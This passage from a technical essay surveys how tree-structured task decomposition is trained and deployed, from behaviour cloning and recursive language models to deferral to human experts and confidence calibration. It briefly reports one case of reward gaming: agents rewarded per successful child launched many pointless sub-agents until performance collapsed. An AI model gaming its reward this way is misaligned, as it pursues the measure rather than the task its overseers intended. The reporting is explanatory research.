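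The squared growth is a worst case, and later theory shows that it can be avoided under certain conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. If the same parameters serve at every step, the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the model can represent the expert's policy, then the clone's shortfall in performance relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to T. Under those conditions, no method of asking the expert for corrections can do better in general without further assumptions.

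Language models normally train with this loss and use the same parameters at every step, so the result is relevant to them. It applies less well to people, who vary from one try to the next. Foster and colleagues prove that squared growth can be unavoidable when experts vary, although it disappears under a condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. They also accept that instability in cloning probably occurs in practice.

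One advantage of trees over long single traces is that every sub-question starts with a clean workspace. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a trained model that reads only the text for its current sub-problem. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, measured the benefit by training very small models to search for forced wins in Go on a 4×4 board. When test searches were longer than any in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% of them exactly, compared with 1.0% for a model that kept everything in one sequence. The sub-problems in a long search look much like those in a short one, so less of the long search is unfamiliar. The recursive model still did far worse on these longer searches than on searches of familiar length, where it reproduced 91.8%.

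### Who produces the traces now

DAgger takes a lot of work from human experts, who have to say what they would do in each workspace the model reaches, including the ones it has already spoiled. Recent projects avoid this by using a second model as the expert.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small models to fix software bugs, with a larger model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, as the teacher. At each turn, either the teacher or the student was chosen at random to act, and the teacher was chosen less often over time. The teacher labelled every situation with the action it would take. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs, the student with 8 billion parameters fixed 29.8% after this training, compared with 23.4% after plain imitation. The gap between the two methods matters more here than the scores themselves, which are far below those of current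 frontier models.

Li and colleagues also measured how much a smaller student's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the student had reached by itself. With plain imitation, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.126 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is direct evidence that more demonstrations can make an imitator worse in its own workspaces.

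*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler variant, in which a student model starts each task and an expert model takes over at a random point. In one run, the student failed to locate a bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The student then trained only on the expert's part of successful runs. This gave a relative improvement of 13% to 14% over ordinary imitation. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the larger student and an open model trained on Claude's traces for the smaller one.

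Those agents worked in one long sequence, whereas *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) used a system in which a model writes code to inspect a long text and call itself on parts of it. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 filtered traces from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a model 60 times its size. Its scores on four tasks rose by a median of 28%, even though the training examples came from unrelated domains. They trained it only to act at the root, because they reasoned that answering a sub-question takes little more than general reasoning ability.

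*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) used partly artificial traces to train a 27-billion-parameter model to solve one task in a chain and hand the next to a fresh copy of itself. A teacher model solved the individual tasks, and a script then added the turns that handed over the next task and submitted the result. The decision to delegate, which Ought most wanted to learn from people, therefore came from the script. During training, a program replaced the copies and supplied their answers. The final dataset had 2,479 dialogues.

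Yang and colleagues generated the traces with algorithms instead of a language model teacher. For Go, they used an exact solver. For logic puzzles, the traces followed a standard backtracking search, which tries a value for one variable and reverses it if the branch fails. A fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters then solved 98% of easy puzzles and 64% of hard ones, although it had trained on no hard puzzles.

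These projects show that models can learn recursive work from fairly few traces, at least when the traces are consistent. But none of the traces record people working through a decomposition tree. A model trained on them copies its teacher's habits or a program's rules, so it may do the work very well without predicting what a human worker would do.

### Demonstrations don't say which mistakes matter

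In 2019 Ought pointed out a weakness of learning from human decompositions. A demonstration shows one good action, but an imperfect imitator will sometimes take a different one, and the demonstration contains no information about how bad that action is.

In the frog example, a model that divides the cell's volume by the frog's gets an absurd answer, although its words are almost the same as the person's. A model that uses mass instead of volume changes more of the words but can still get a good answer. Behaviour cloning rewards the model for giving high probability to the person's exact words, so it may well penalise the harmless change more than the serious error.

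This would not matter for a perfect imitator, and Wu and colleagues found that it mattered little early in training. With a 6-billion-parameter model at the lowest level of the tree, 5,000 demonstrations plus 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 10,000 demonstrations. But 10,000 of each clearly beat 20,000 demonstrations. Comparisons were also over three times faster to collect, at about 1.8 minutes each. So it makes sense to start with demonstrations and switch to comparisons once the model is reasonably good.

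People judged each summary only against the text the model had received, and training passed no reward from one node to another. A summary could therefore win its comparison even if it left out a small clue from chapter 2 that the whole plot depended on.

Checking the final result does not fully solve this either. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs in which the repaired software passed its tests, but training on some of those runs made the student much worse. In many of these harmful runs, the agent read files over and over before succeeding. The researchers had to remove runs that repeated an identical action three times in a row or read files at least 20 times in a row.

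Training on feedback about quality also makes a model less useful for predicting people. If a person misreads a question 2% of the time, a model that predicts people well should misread it about 2% of the time too, but training on comparisons teaches the model not to. Reinforcement learning also narrowed the range of summaries that Wu and colleagues' model produced, and at one point the model strongly favoured openings of the form "[X] reflects". A model trained this way may be the better worker, but the cloned model is the more natural choice for estimating what people would have done.

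### What distillation discards

Distillation seems to defeat Ought's purpose in recording small steps, because the model X trains only on questions and final answers, not on the steps the tree took to reach them. If people could have answered the questions directly, it is hard to see what the tree added, since a small group working normally could have supplied the same training data much more cheaply.

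The case for the tree is much stronger when nobody could have answered the question directly, because the tree is then the only human source for the final answer. The steps are no longer needed once they have produced that answer. In the amplification scheme, the decomposition also defines what counts as a good answer. For example, people comparing two designs for a transit system have to decide how to weigh cost against usefulness, and X is supposed to learn those judgements from how they combine the sub-answers.

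Still, X need not reach its answers the way the tree did. Christiano and colleagues expected X to find its own methods, including shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They considered this an advantage because working through separate pieces can be very inefficient. But it also makes X harder to trust, because even if a person approved every step in the tree, they haven't approved the methods X uses instead.

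In the Go experiment, models trained on full traces still reached some correct answers through invalid reasoning. The model that kept everything in one sequence gave the correct final verdict for 96.9% of familiar positions, but its score fell to 81.6% when Yang and colleagues also required its written search to be a valid proof. The recursive model's score fell only from 99.2% to 96.9%. The gap between the two scores may be smaller for questions with more possible answers, because a verdict has only two possible values, which makes guessing and shortcuts unusually effective. A model trained on answers alone would not produce a written search to check.

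A partial safeguard is to check some of X's answers by having H' split the question again and comparing the results. This would catch cases where X's answers no longer match the tree's. It would miss errors that X also makes on the sub-questions, because the new answer depends on X too. Catching those errors requires splitting the sub-questions in turn, which soon takes as much work as running the full tree.

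The other option is to imitate the workers but keep the tree. Wu and colleagues did this with their book summaries, so a reader could trace a doubtful statement down through the levels to the original passage. They did not try distillation, partly because one model would have had to read an entire book at once, which was far beyond their models' abilities. Distillation would also have saved little computation, since most of it went into reading the passages at the bottom of the tree. With about 200 passages per book, keeping every step was practical. For a tree with millions of nodes, it may be necessary to distil the lower levels and record only the steps near the top.

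## Calling a general-purpose model at each node

An imitator has to learn from thousands of recorded human actions, while a general-purpose language model needs only a prompt that sets out the task and the contents of the workspace. Ought switched from imitators to general-purpose models with its ICE (Interactive Composition Explorer) library.

### One program, three kinds of worker

An ICE program, called a recipe, writes the text for each node and combines the replies. When it needs a reply it calls an "agent", and the code doesn't specify whether that agent is a model or a person. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, explain that a setting on the command line decides:

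- In machine mode a language model answers, which at the time was usually GPT-3.
- In human mode the person running the recipe types the answers.
- In augmented mode that person answers too, but the model's answer appears as the default.

In the terms of Ought's 2018 scheme, the recipe serves as the transition function T, and the mode selects the worker policy π.

One recipe uses a model to judge whether each paragraph of a research paper answers a given question. The model handles all the paragraphs at once and gives each a probability, which the recipe uses to rank them. In an example about a trial's study population, the model gave the opening paragraph a 2.5% chance of containing the answer. A person might well have said yes, because that paragraph mentions preschool children in parts of sub-Saharan Africa. A person would also have to read the paragraphs one at a time and would soon learn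 what the study was about, which is context that no single model call has.

Another recipe creates two agents, Alice and Bob, and has them debate. Stuhlmüller and colleagues point out that one agent would be enough, because agents in ICE have no hidden state, "except for humans". In human mode, the same person plays both sides and remembers what each was planning to say.

The recipes also appear to have been written for models. The simplest prompt ends with an opening quotation mark, and the program cuts the reply off at the closing one. This suited GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, but a person would find it an odd way to ask a question.

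### Saving and rerunning a worker

Ought had noted that "humans are not functional data structures", meaning that nobody can save a person's state of mind and resume from it several times. Suppose a worker has just found the size of an American football field. One colleague wants to ask the worker about soccer fields next, and another wants to ask something else, as if the soccer question had never come up. Ought proposed giving each follow-up to a different person, along with the written workspace, and accepting the loss of anything the first worker knew but had not written down.

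A plain model call loses nothing in this way, because the text it receives is its entire state. A program can send the same text again for each follow-up, or change one word to see the effect. The replies may differ, since model output is usually partly random, but no reply influences the next, as it could with a person who remembers their first answer.

Waiting for sub-answers is also no longer a problem, because the system stores the parent's text and reloads it when the sub-answer arrives. However, these advantages depend on the design, since an agent that carries private notes from one node to the next is no longer stateless.

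### Why a prompted model is not an imitator

The human predictor of the previous section learns to match a particular worker, H. If P_H(a | w) is the probability that H takes action a in workspace w, training aims for:

π(a | w) ≈ P_H(a | w)

A prompted model M gives a different policy:

π(a | w) = M(a | p, w)

Here p is the prompt. M's developers trained it before anybody built the tree, without comparing its actions with H's. M first learned to predict a vast amount of mostly human text. Its developers then trained it to follow instructions and rewarded answers that people preferred or that passed a check. The resulting assistant draws on what many people have written but does not imitate any one of them.

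Early prompts relied more on imitation. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) used text-davinci-002, a descendant of GPT-3. Plain instructions did worse than prompts written to look like a kind of document that tends to contain good reasoning, such as a textbook on evaluating scientific papers or a post on a statistics forum. The model then imitated the genre the prompt writer had chosen. Reppert and colleagues expected later models to need this less, and did not test it systematically.

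In a newer example, Zhang and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5 and then used it with Qwen3-Coder. Qwen3-Coder delegated almost everything, making thousands of calls for basic tasks, until the researchers added a sentence warning it not to. Two good predictors of the same person would have split the tasks in much the same way. With prompted models, the worker policy depends on both the model and the prompt, so changing either one produces a different worker.

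### Iterated Decomposition

When Ought put models at the nodes, people moved to programming the tree. In Reppert and colleagues' method, a developer starts with a simple decomposition and runs it on papers for which the correct answers are known. The developer then reads the trace in ICE to find which step failed, fixes that step, and repeats the process.

They started with the method Elicit used at the time, in which a small model ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and text-davinci-002 answered using the top-ranked one.

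One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The baseline wrongly answered no for 14 trials, and in every case it had failed to select the paragraph that most clearly stated that a placebo was used. The repair had two branches, based on how the researchers read such papers. One listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any of them looked like a placebo group. The other asked about each paragraph separately and combined the answers.

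Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but the traces showed that almost all of the gain came from the paragraph branch. The other branch reached no clear answer because it kept finding that participants might be able to tell which group they were in. A simple keyword search for terms such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, so this task hardly needed a tree. On the harder task of describing the placebo, the keyword search scored 10% and the final tree scored 65%. That test covered only 20 trials, of which the tree described 13 correctly, compared with 5 for the baseline.

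Another task was to report how well participants had kept to their treatment. In 51 cases the baseline wrongly reported that the paper did not mention this, and all 51 came from selecting the wrong paragraph. The repair used the model's own probabilities. After each paragraph, the program measured how likely the model found the sentence "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If that sentence has t tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁ to x_t, the score is:

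exp( (1/t) Σ log p(x_i | everything before x_i) )

A low score means the model assigned the sentence a low probability, so the paragraph probably contains an answer. This method raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%. It has no equivalent for human workers, because nobody can read their probabilities directly.

The remaining errors were often missing details. For example, the model would report that compliance was good without giving the figures. Adding a few expert-written answers to the prompt helped correct this.

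| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether a trial used a placebo | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in a paper | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each trial | 55% | 86% |
| Describe how well participants kept to the treatment | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

The last row is the best evidence that the repairs generalize, because Reppert and colleagues developed them on medical trials. The figures are now out of date, since much of the work went into finding the right paragraph and a current model can read a whole paper in one call.

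The developers chose nearly every split in these trees, decomposing each type of question once, and the model answered the sub-questions. Reppert and colleagues expected models to eventually take over the decomposing and debugging too.

### Recursive language models

In the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, the model chooses the split while it works. The procedure is:

1. Store the user's text as a variable in a Python programming environment. Tell the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to access it.
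2. Let the model write code, which can search the text, cut it into pieces, or call a model on each piece.
3. Run the code, keep its results in variables, and show the model a shortened version of anything it prints.
4. Repeat until the code has stored a final answer.

The variable works like one of Ought's pointers, since the model can pass text on without reading it. Delegation also takes far less effort with code. Ought's participants had to type every sub-question, while a loop of a few lines can issue thousands.

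Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 at the top and the smaller GPT-5-mini for most of the sub-calls. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no sub-calls | One level of sub-calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Answer questions about a code repository | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Classify the entries in a long list and add up the results | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
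| Find all pairs of entries that meet a condition | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 scored zero because the documents did not fit into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. But nearly all of the improvement on that task came from letting the model search the text with code, before it asked any sub-questions. Sub-questions clearly helped only on the last two tasks, which require a judgement about nearly every entry or pair. So the success of a recursive language model is not always evidence for decomposition. The figures for pairs are also rough, because that test had only 20 questions.

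More levels can hurt performance. With Qwen3-Coder in every role, the score on the classification task fell from 48.0 with one level to 26.0 with two. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors in its code, and with two levels the sub-calls also wrote code.

The model chooses the split in these systems, but people still guide it with examples and hints. Worked examples in the prompt improved the first split the model tried, even when they were unrelated to the task. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone, 50.6% as a recursive language model, and 65.6% when the prompt also contained hints about how to decompose the problems. On the mathematics problems, recursion without hints reduced the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding hints raised it to 32.0%. The same model answered the sub-questions with and without hints, so the weak point was choosing the split. The people who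 wrote the hints were still doing part of the worker's job.

### What depth adds in theory

The recursive models of Yang and colleagues use only two commands. "Call" pauses the current node and opens a new one containing just the sub-question. "Return" discards the new node's working and passes its answer back to the parent.

Yang and colleagues make Ought's claim of computational universality more precise by proving what a worker can solve when it sees only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, S, is at least as large as the input.

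- Without recursion, a model can solve only problems that take time up to roughly S².
- With unlimited levels of recursion, it can solve any problem that takes time up to 2^O(S), which is exponential in S.
- With a fixed number of levels, recursion can do no more than a single model that periodically summarises its notes.

In theory, then, recursion gets its advantage from depth. These results show that suitable splits exist but do not show that a model will find them. The construction may also need exponentially many levels, and it repeats sub-questions unless the system stores their answers.

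The saving in visible text was also large in practice. In the Go experiment, the recursive model never had more than 54 tokens in view, compared with up to 16,356 for the model that kept everything in one sequence. For the logic puzzles, Yang and colleagues showed every node the original problem, whereas workers in factored cognition do not see the whole problem.

The model issues the calls in both experiments, but people had already decided how to split the problem when they chose the algorithm that generated its training traces.

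### Training models to direct sub-agents

Several systems from 2026 use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to delegate and what. In the method of Gandhi and colleagues, one model acts at every node and each node receives its own reward:

R = s + λ × (average of s over the node's children)

Here s is a score from 0 to 1 for solving the node's own task, and λ sets the size of the bonus for successful delegation. If λ is 0.4 and a node solves its own task while one of its two children succeeds, the node's reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Averaging over the children is important because when Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of successful children instead, the model learned to launch many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and its success rate eventually collapsed.

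The model trained on medium-difficulty tasks in a crafting game, where making one item requires making others first. It then solved 88% of hard tasks, compared with 20% for a single agent with the same training tasks and enough context. Training allowed six levels of delegation, but the model used up to ten on harder problems.

On a test of 50 web research questions, it solved 40%, while the single agent solved 24%. It was about 18 times slower on the questions both solved. Each sub-question usually depended on the answer to the previous one, so only 1.6% of the delegated tasks ran in parallel.

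Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator, the agent at the top that creates and directs the others. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), its technical report, describes the sub-agents as frozen: they are fixed copies from an earlier stage of training. The reason is that a correct final answer does not show that every sub-agent did well, and a wrong one does not show that they all failed. Training everything together would make it hard to know which behaviour to reward. The orchestrator's reward is:

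r = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards creating sub-agents, because the orchestrator otherwise tends to do everything itself. The middle term rewards completed sub-tasks, to discourage the orchestrator from creating sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The last term measures the quality of the final result. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so that only the final result counts by the end.

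In broad searches for many items, this raised the F1 score from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. The F1 score combines the share of the right items that the system found with the share of its items that were right. Kimi advertises up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, with no predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, reports that the next version, K2.6, extends this to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, and that the full details of the training algorithm are not public.

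People still influenced the splits, because Moonshot filled the training set with tasks that one agent could hardly finish within its step limit. The prompts contained no instruction to delegate, but delegating was the easiest way to succeed.

Other projects concentrate on the orchestrator. In *E³-Orch* (2026), it learns from rewards for performance, cost and complete plans, while the agents below it stay frozen. In *AOrchestra* (2026), it learns by behaviour cloning from expert traces, which is closer to Ought's human predictor. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the orchestrator model writes each sub-agent's goal, the context it will see, the tools it may use and its budget. Together these are nearly a complete specification of a node in Ought's scheme.

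A learned way of splitting tasks can carry over to larger ones. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab used reinforcement learning to train the top node of a recursive language model on short tasks, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Its scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with its scores on the short ones. This did not happen when the same model worked without a tree. They attribute the difference to the way a long task splits into calls that each resemble those seen in training, even if the whole task does not.

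The kind of split matters for this. A more conventional coding agent with sub-agents learned habits that worked on short texts but failed on long ones, such as having the sub-agents read fixed portions of the text or writing out long lists by hand.

### Who chooses the split

In Ought's design, the worker at each node both chose the sub-questions and answered them. If a programmer chooses the sub-questions instead, the model takes over only the answering, however good it is.

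| System | Who or what chooses the split | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| *Iterated Decomposition* | The programmer, with a few choices by the model | The splits, correct answers and repairs |
| Recursive models of Yang and colleagues | A model imitating an algorithm | The algorithm |
| Recursive language models | The model at the top, and lower ones if the depth limit allows | Instructions, examples and sometimes hints |
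| K2.5 | A trained orchestrator | Training tasks and rewards |
| Gandhi and colleagues' agents | The same trained model at every node | Training tasks, rewards and a depth limit |

The last two systems replace the most human work, but their rewards measure the choice of sub-questions only indirectly. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) criticises rewarding solved sub-tasks because a high success rate does not show that they were the right sub-tasks to create. In the frog example from the previous section, a sub-agent that correctly reports the frog's colour has completed its task, but its answer does not help estimate the number of cells.

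*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* addresses this problem by training the same model to decompose tasks, solve them and judge whether the delegated work succeeded. This training helps when sub-tasks depend on one another but adds little when they are shallow and nearly independent. The model still judges the work after delegating it. The main evidence that a sub-question was worth asking is the success of the whole tree, which is a weak signal when hundreds of sub-agents contributed to the result.

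## Deciding which nodes go to a person and which to a model

In a hybrid tree, people work at some nodes, and models or stored answers handle the rest. Using people at every node costs too much, but models may make errors that a person would have avoided. The choice can be made separately at each node.

### The cost of one node

Suppose a worker costs c dollars and errs with probability e, and an error at this node does D dollars of damage. The expected cost of using that worker is:

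c + e × D

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compares language models this way, with extra terms for waiting time and for questions a model declines to answer. It calls D the price of error, the most a user would pay to avoid one mistake.

Suppose a model call costs $0.02 and is wrong 5% of the time. A person who takes ten minutes at $30 an hour costs $5 and is wrong 2% of the time. The person is worth paying for only if an error costs more than about $166, which is the extra $4.98 divided by the 3-point difference in error rates.

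A third option is for the model to flag 10% of the nodes as doubtful and pass them to the person. Suppose the flagged nodes include four of every five errors the model would have made.

| Who does the work | Cost of work | Error rate | Total if an error costs $50 | Total if an error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $0.02 | 5% | $2.52 | $50.02 |
| Person | $5.00 | 2% | $6.00 | $25.00 |
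| Model, with flagged nodes going to the person | $0.52 | 1.2% | $1.12 | $12.52 |

The third option is cheapest in both cases, but only because the model tends to flag the nodes it would get wrong. If it flagged 10% of nodes at random, the last figure would be $47.52. The example also assumes that the person's error rate is 2% on flagged nodes, the same as on the others. If all of the person's errors fell on the flagged nodes, the combined error rate would be 3%, and at $1,000 an error it would be cheaper to use the person for every node.

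D is usually the hardest number to estimate. Zellinger and Thomson put it at about $333 for a medical diagnosis, multiplying a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by a roughly 1 in 1,500 chance that a mistake leads to a lawsuit. This includes the cost to the doctor but not the harm to the patient. In a tree, D also depends on what the parent does with the answer. For a wrong sub-answer, D is small if the parent notices the mistake, but as large as for a wrong final answer if the parent copies it upward.

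Waiting can matter as much as money. Zellinger and Thomson found that, on difficult mathematics questions, slower reasoning models were worth using once an error cost more than $0.01. That threshold rose to $10 when waiting cost $10 a minute. People are slower still, and a node given to a person delays every node above it.

### Why the model has to know when to abstain

If each automated action independently has a probability q of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that n actions are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 1%, 100 actions are all correct about 37% of the time. When q is 0.1%, the chance is about 90% for 100 actions and about 37% for 1,000. Because unnoticed errors accumulate in this way, Ought wanted imitators that abstain in unfamiliar workspaces.

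Only unnoticed errors count here. A model that would be wrong at 5% of nodes can reduce its unnoticed errors to 1% of nodes by abstaining at four fifths of the nodes it would get wrong. It could also reach 1% by abstaining at almost every node, but then people would do nearly all the work again.

Checking that a model meets such a target also takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, somebody has to check about 300 automated actions and find no errors. For 0.1%, they have to check about 3,000, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

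### Predicting Slow Judgments

In *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought and researchers at Oxford worked on predicting people's judgments and knowing how far to trust the predictions. Slow judgments, which take careful thought or research, are expensive to collect, so the researchers hoped to predict them mainly from people's quick guesses.

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues asked volunteers how likely statements were to be true. Some statements were rough numerical comparisons, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. Others were claims by American politicians and journalists that PolitiFact had already fact-checked. For the comparisons, volunteers had 15 seconds to answer, then another 60 seconds and a final 180 seconds to revise their answer. For the political claims, these periods were 30, 90 and 360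 seconds, and volunteers could search the web.

The project collected 18,577 judgments on 2,379 comparisons and 7,974 judgments on 1,769 political claims. The algorithms then had to predict a particular person's slow judgment on a particular question. The table gives their mean squared error.

| Prediction method | Comparisons | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
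| Neural network that learns a profile of each person and question | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Regression on all judgments of the same question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Predict the correct answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average response, given the correct answer | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The regression ignored the wording of the question and who was answering, so it couldn't help with a question nobody had answered yet, which is where a tree needs a predictor. Using the correct answer as the prediction did much worse than always predicting 50%, because people are often unsure or wrong.

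Quick guesses reduced the need for slow judgments. When the researchers hid all but about 3% of the slow judgments in the training data, the best error on the comparisons rose only from 0.098 to 0.112. But this is weak evidence about harder tasks, because the slow judgments differed little from the quick ones.

That similarity was one problem with the dataset. Another was that half the volunteers answered five questions or fewer, so differences in skill were hard to tell from noise. There were also too few questions for the algorithms to learn to predict from a question's wording how hard people would find it. Two of the researchers tried to predict the judgments by hand and did about as well as a simple model, which suggests that there were few obvious patterns.

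Ought concluded that it had gained little relative to the work involved, which included about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, and decided to wait until it could use data from its own trees. A current language model would know far more of the correct answers, but the last row of the table suggests that this alone would not have made the project succeed. On the comparisons, knowing the truth and people's average response to it was less useful than seeing how other people had answered.

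### Choosing between a fast model and a slow tree

The same decision comes up when the choice is between a single model call and a tree of them. *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed a system that always calls a distilled model once, then decides whether to also run a decomposition of up to n calls. For instance, the distilled model might reliably answer 8 × 7 in one call, but 79,332 × 2,927 might need to be broken into smaller steps.

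They suggested two ways to decide. One is to run both the fast model and the slower decomposition tree on every training question, so that the system can learn when the tree is worth running. The other is to train the fast model to give calibrated confidence, so that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The system then runs the tree whenever confidence is low. The same rule could save work during training, since there is no reason to decompose questions the fast model already gets right.

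The people who proposed this were not working on it themselves. They noted that the game-playing program AlphaZero did very well while using a fixed share of its remaining time on each move, so they wanted any adaptive rule compared with simple rules like that one.

### Learning to defer

A threshold on the model's confidence ignores how likely the person is to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier, which answers, together with a rejector, which decides whether to pass the question to an expert. If all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the best rule is to defer when:

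P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model's best answer is right | x)

Here x is the model's input. If asking the expert has a cost k, measured as a fraction of the damage from an error, the expert's chance of being right must exceed the model's by at least k. In the earlier example, k is about 0.1 when an error costs $50 and 0.005 when it costs $1,000. Chow's older rule assumes that deferring has a fixed total cost c and lets the model answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. That works if the expert is equally reliable on everything, but people are more reliable on some questions than on others.

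Training the two parts together also lets the classifier concentrate on questions the expert finds hard. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a simulated expert whose answers followed the choices of real crowdworkers. The expert was right 95.2% of the time overall, but only 91.0% of the time on cats. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time and sent the expert about 48% of the images. Another method trained the classifier separately and then compared its confidence with the expert's. It sent the expert only about 21% of the images, but was right only 95.1% of the time, no better than the expert alone.

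The rejector had to learn from the expert's answers, here on 5,000 images. A hybrid tree would need similar records of answers from the people at its nodes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists later research that extends the method to several experts, to cases where some expert labels are missing, and to question answering with language models.

A hybrid can also have faults that neither worker has alone. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often each system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier, 0.03 for the simulated expert, and 0.449 for a hybrid that chose between them by comparing their confidence.

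### Model cascades

A cascade sends each question to a cheap model first and passes it to a more expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is low. In a hybrid tree, the last step can be a person. But a question that reaches the last step incurs the cost and delay of every step.

Zellinger and Thomson found that using the large model alone usually beat a cascade once an error cost as little as $0.10. But one cascade, which started with Llama 3.1 405B, beat the large model even when an error cost up to $10,000. Llama was fairly weak on its own but signalled its uncertainty well. So the best first worker may be the one that best recognises its own mistakes, even if another is more accurate.

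Small models are often overconfident. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the stated confidence of the small models tested was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy.

Small and large models also tend to fail on the same questions. In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) use this by letting the small model abstain without passing the question to the large one. On average across six benchmarks, this cut costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, while abstentions rose by 4.1%. In a hybrid tree, early abstention would mean sending some nodes straight from the cheapest model to a person.

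### How well stated confidence predicts errors

The easiest way to get a signal is to ask the model how sure it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% scores 0.1875.

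The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, while five models did worse than honest guessing. A human volunteer with web access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite getting only 70.5% of the answers right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored about 0.208 and Gemini about 0.143, so the volunteer's confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But this result comes from only one person, and a quarter of the questions were designed to be unknowable, which may have made it easy to tell when to be unsure.

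*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested newer models on 41 questions about financial documents, asking each question three times. With only the relevant documents available, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers at least 90% confidence, but 21 were wrong. Rescaling could lower its average confidence from 98% to a more accurate 83% but would do little to show which answers to send to a person.

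Claude Fable 5 did better. A rule that sent every answer below 90% confidence to a person would have sent 26 of its 123 answers, including 8 of its 13 errors. The remaining 97 answers would still have included 5 errors, or about 5%, far too many for a long chain of automated actions. However, most of these questions were larger than a typical node because they required several linked look-ups. All six models in the study correctly answered every question designed to need only two. Sánchez's grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so the true error rates are probably lower.

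A model can be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether models could judge an author's age from their writing, and found that stated confidence was uninformative or inverted for five of six models. For three of them, sending people the low-confidence answers would have given them the ones that needed checking less. A confidence threshold that works for one kind of node therefore needs testing again on another.

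There is evidence that models hold better information about their own accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a well-calibrated internal signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the confidence models state. Adjusting the output to match that signal greatly reduced the calibration error, but this requires access to the model's activations. Training can also help. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), nearly all of a model's errors initially came with confidence above 50%, but after training most came with lower confidence, and its accuracy did not fall.

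### When a person edits the model's draft

The model can also write a draft at every node for a person to correct, as in ICE's augmented mode. The draft changes what the person decides, so this combines the model's speed with the person's judgment less well than it seems to.

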